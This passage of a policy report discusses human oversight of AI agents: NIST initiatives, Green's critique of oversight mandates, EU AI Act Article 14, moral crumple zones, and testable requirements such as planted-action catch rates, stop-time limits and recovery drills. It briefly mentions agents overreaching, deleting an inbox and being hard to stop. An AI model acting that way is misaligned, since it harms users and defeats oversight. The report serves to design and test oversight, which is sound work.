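More detailed US standards are still in preparation. The standards agency NIST launched an initiative on agents in February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced AI Agent Standards Initiative*. NIST also asked the public about human supervision and escalation, as the law firm Pillsbury reported. It plans separate sets of security controls for single agents and for groups of agents. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed an update of its incident-response guidelines as future work.

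### The argument over mandates

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that people can't provide the oversight these policies require. People are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong, so adding a reviewer fixes little. Worse, the reviewer's presence can make a flawed system seem acceptable, leading a government to adopt a tool it should have rejected.

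Green's case is strongest where a system is approved because human oversight is promised. In an invented example, a benefits office decides 100,000 claims a year, and its staff wrongly refuse 3,000. A new tool would wrongly refuse 5,000. Reviewers who catch 14% of these errors would correct 700 and leave 4,300. If the office would have bought the tool anyway, requiring review spares 700 people a wrongful refusal. If it bought the tool only because the promise of review made it seem safe, 1,300 more people are wrongly refused each year than before.

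This criticism also applies more strongly to required approvals than to required stop controls. A reviewer has to spot each mistake among many good decisions, while someone pressing stop may have already noticed an obvious problem, such as an agent emptying an inbox. A stop control can still give false reassurance, but a tester can check whether it works by pressing it.

Anthropic objects to mandates for a different reason. In its study of how people use agents, it argued that requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that it matters more whether people can monitor an agent and step in effectively. Anthropic sells agents and would benefit from lighter rules, but its experiment on dangerous commands supports the argument. In Yan's experiment, however, approving each action stopped more overreach than writing standing rules did, which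 is a reason not to take the argument too far.

Article 14 contains no such mandate, apart from the two-person check. It mostly requires that people be able to understand, override and stop a system, which is close to what Anthropic recommends. The problem is that a company can say its users are able to intervene without finding out whether they do.

Mitchell and colleagues would put more of the burden on developers and deployers. They say governance frameworks describe what overseers should do but rarely ask whether anyone could manage it at each decision. They recommend better prompts, breaks and planted errors, but they also want employers to choose reviewers who know the subject, drop productivity targets that discourage careful review, and have staff regularly do the underlying work without AI. They add that reviewers should not benefit from the approval. A developer working alone can't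 meet this condition, since they want the task finished and are the only person available to check it.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how a person who had little control over a system can be blamed for its failure. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

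Approval prompts could easily make a reviewer look responsible for an action they had no way to judge. If a developer approves `python3 setup.py` and the script deletes a database, the developer's name appears in the log next to the command, even though the prompt never showed what the script would do. IMDA holds both the organisations that deploy agents and the people who oversee them accountable. That is fair to a reviewer who had the time and information to judge the action, but not to one who had neither. Article 26's duties on deployers help a little, because a reviewer who was given no training or authority can point to the employer's failure to provide it.

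### Requirements that someone could test

Green would require agencies to produce evidence that their oversight works before they use an algorithm. Regulators could do the same for AI agents by requiring results from oversight instead of the presence of a person. The figures in this table are illustrative.

| Common requirement | Testable version |
|---|---|
| People can oversee the agent effectively | The safeguards together stop at least 80% of planted harmful actions, late in a session as well as early, and refuse no more than 2% of harmless ones |
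| The agent has a stop button | All activity ends within 10 seconds of someone pressing it, including subagents and background jobs, and nothing is left half-finished |
| The organisation has a recovery plan | Staff restore a damaged test copy of the data within an hour, and the stopped agent stays off until a person restarts it |

The strength of the evidence depends on the number of tests. With 100 planted actions, the safeguards would have to stop at least 87 to show with 95% confidence that the catch rate is at least 80%.

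The testers in Anthropic's experiment would fall far short of the catch-rate target. Auto mode would meet it on the same commands but fail outright on the deliberately ambiguous tasks that Ji and colleagues gave it. Because a company that chose its own planted actions could determine the result, an independent tester should choose them, keep them secret and change them regularly.

A catch-rate requirement might also lead companies to drop the person, since software did better in that experiment. Article 14 wouldn't allow this for a high-risk system, because it requires human oversight. A rule could separately name the decisions that need an accountable person, such as large payments, so that nobody mistakes that person's signature for evidence that the payment is correct.

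The time limit for stopping an agent should depend on how fast the agent can do damage. If it does h dollars of damage per second and the organisation can tolerate D dollars of damage after someone presses stop, the limit is D/h seconds. The email-deleting agent in the earlier example does $5 of damage per second, so a tolerance of $50 allows 10 seconds. Testers should compare the limit with the slowest stop in many trials, including some where a tool hangs or the user is on a phone. Yue's agent would have failed this test because she had to go to another computer to stop it.

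The test should include faults that the software has to detect and halt by itself, because a fast stop button is little use overnight if nobody presses it for hours.

Recovery drills would expose backups that exist but don't work. They should include actions that the agent's own undo function can't reverse, such as deleting branches on a test server. They should also check that resuming the task doesn't repeat a payment or resend an email.

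Article 14 divides oversight measures between the provider and the deployer, which suggests that this testing could be divided the same way. A provider can test its stop control once for all its customers, but only the deployer can test its own reviewers and backups. The effort should depend on the stakes, because a small firm can't plant hundreds of test commands to protect a folder of drafts.

Publishing test results could protect reviewers from unfair blame. If trained staff miss most planted commands of a certain kind, one person's failure to catch a real one is more likely to reflect a weakness in the gate than in the person. Failed tests also need consequences, or companies could keep using agents that nobody can supervise properly. A deployer that can't reach the required catch rate could restrict the agent's permissions until missed mistakes can do little harm.
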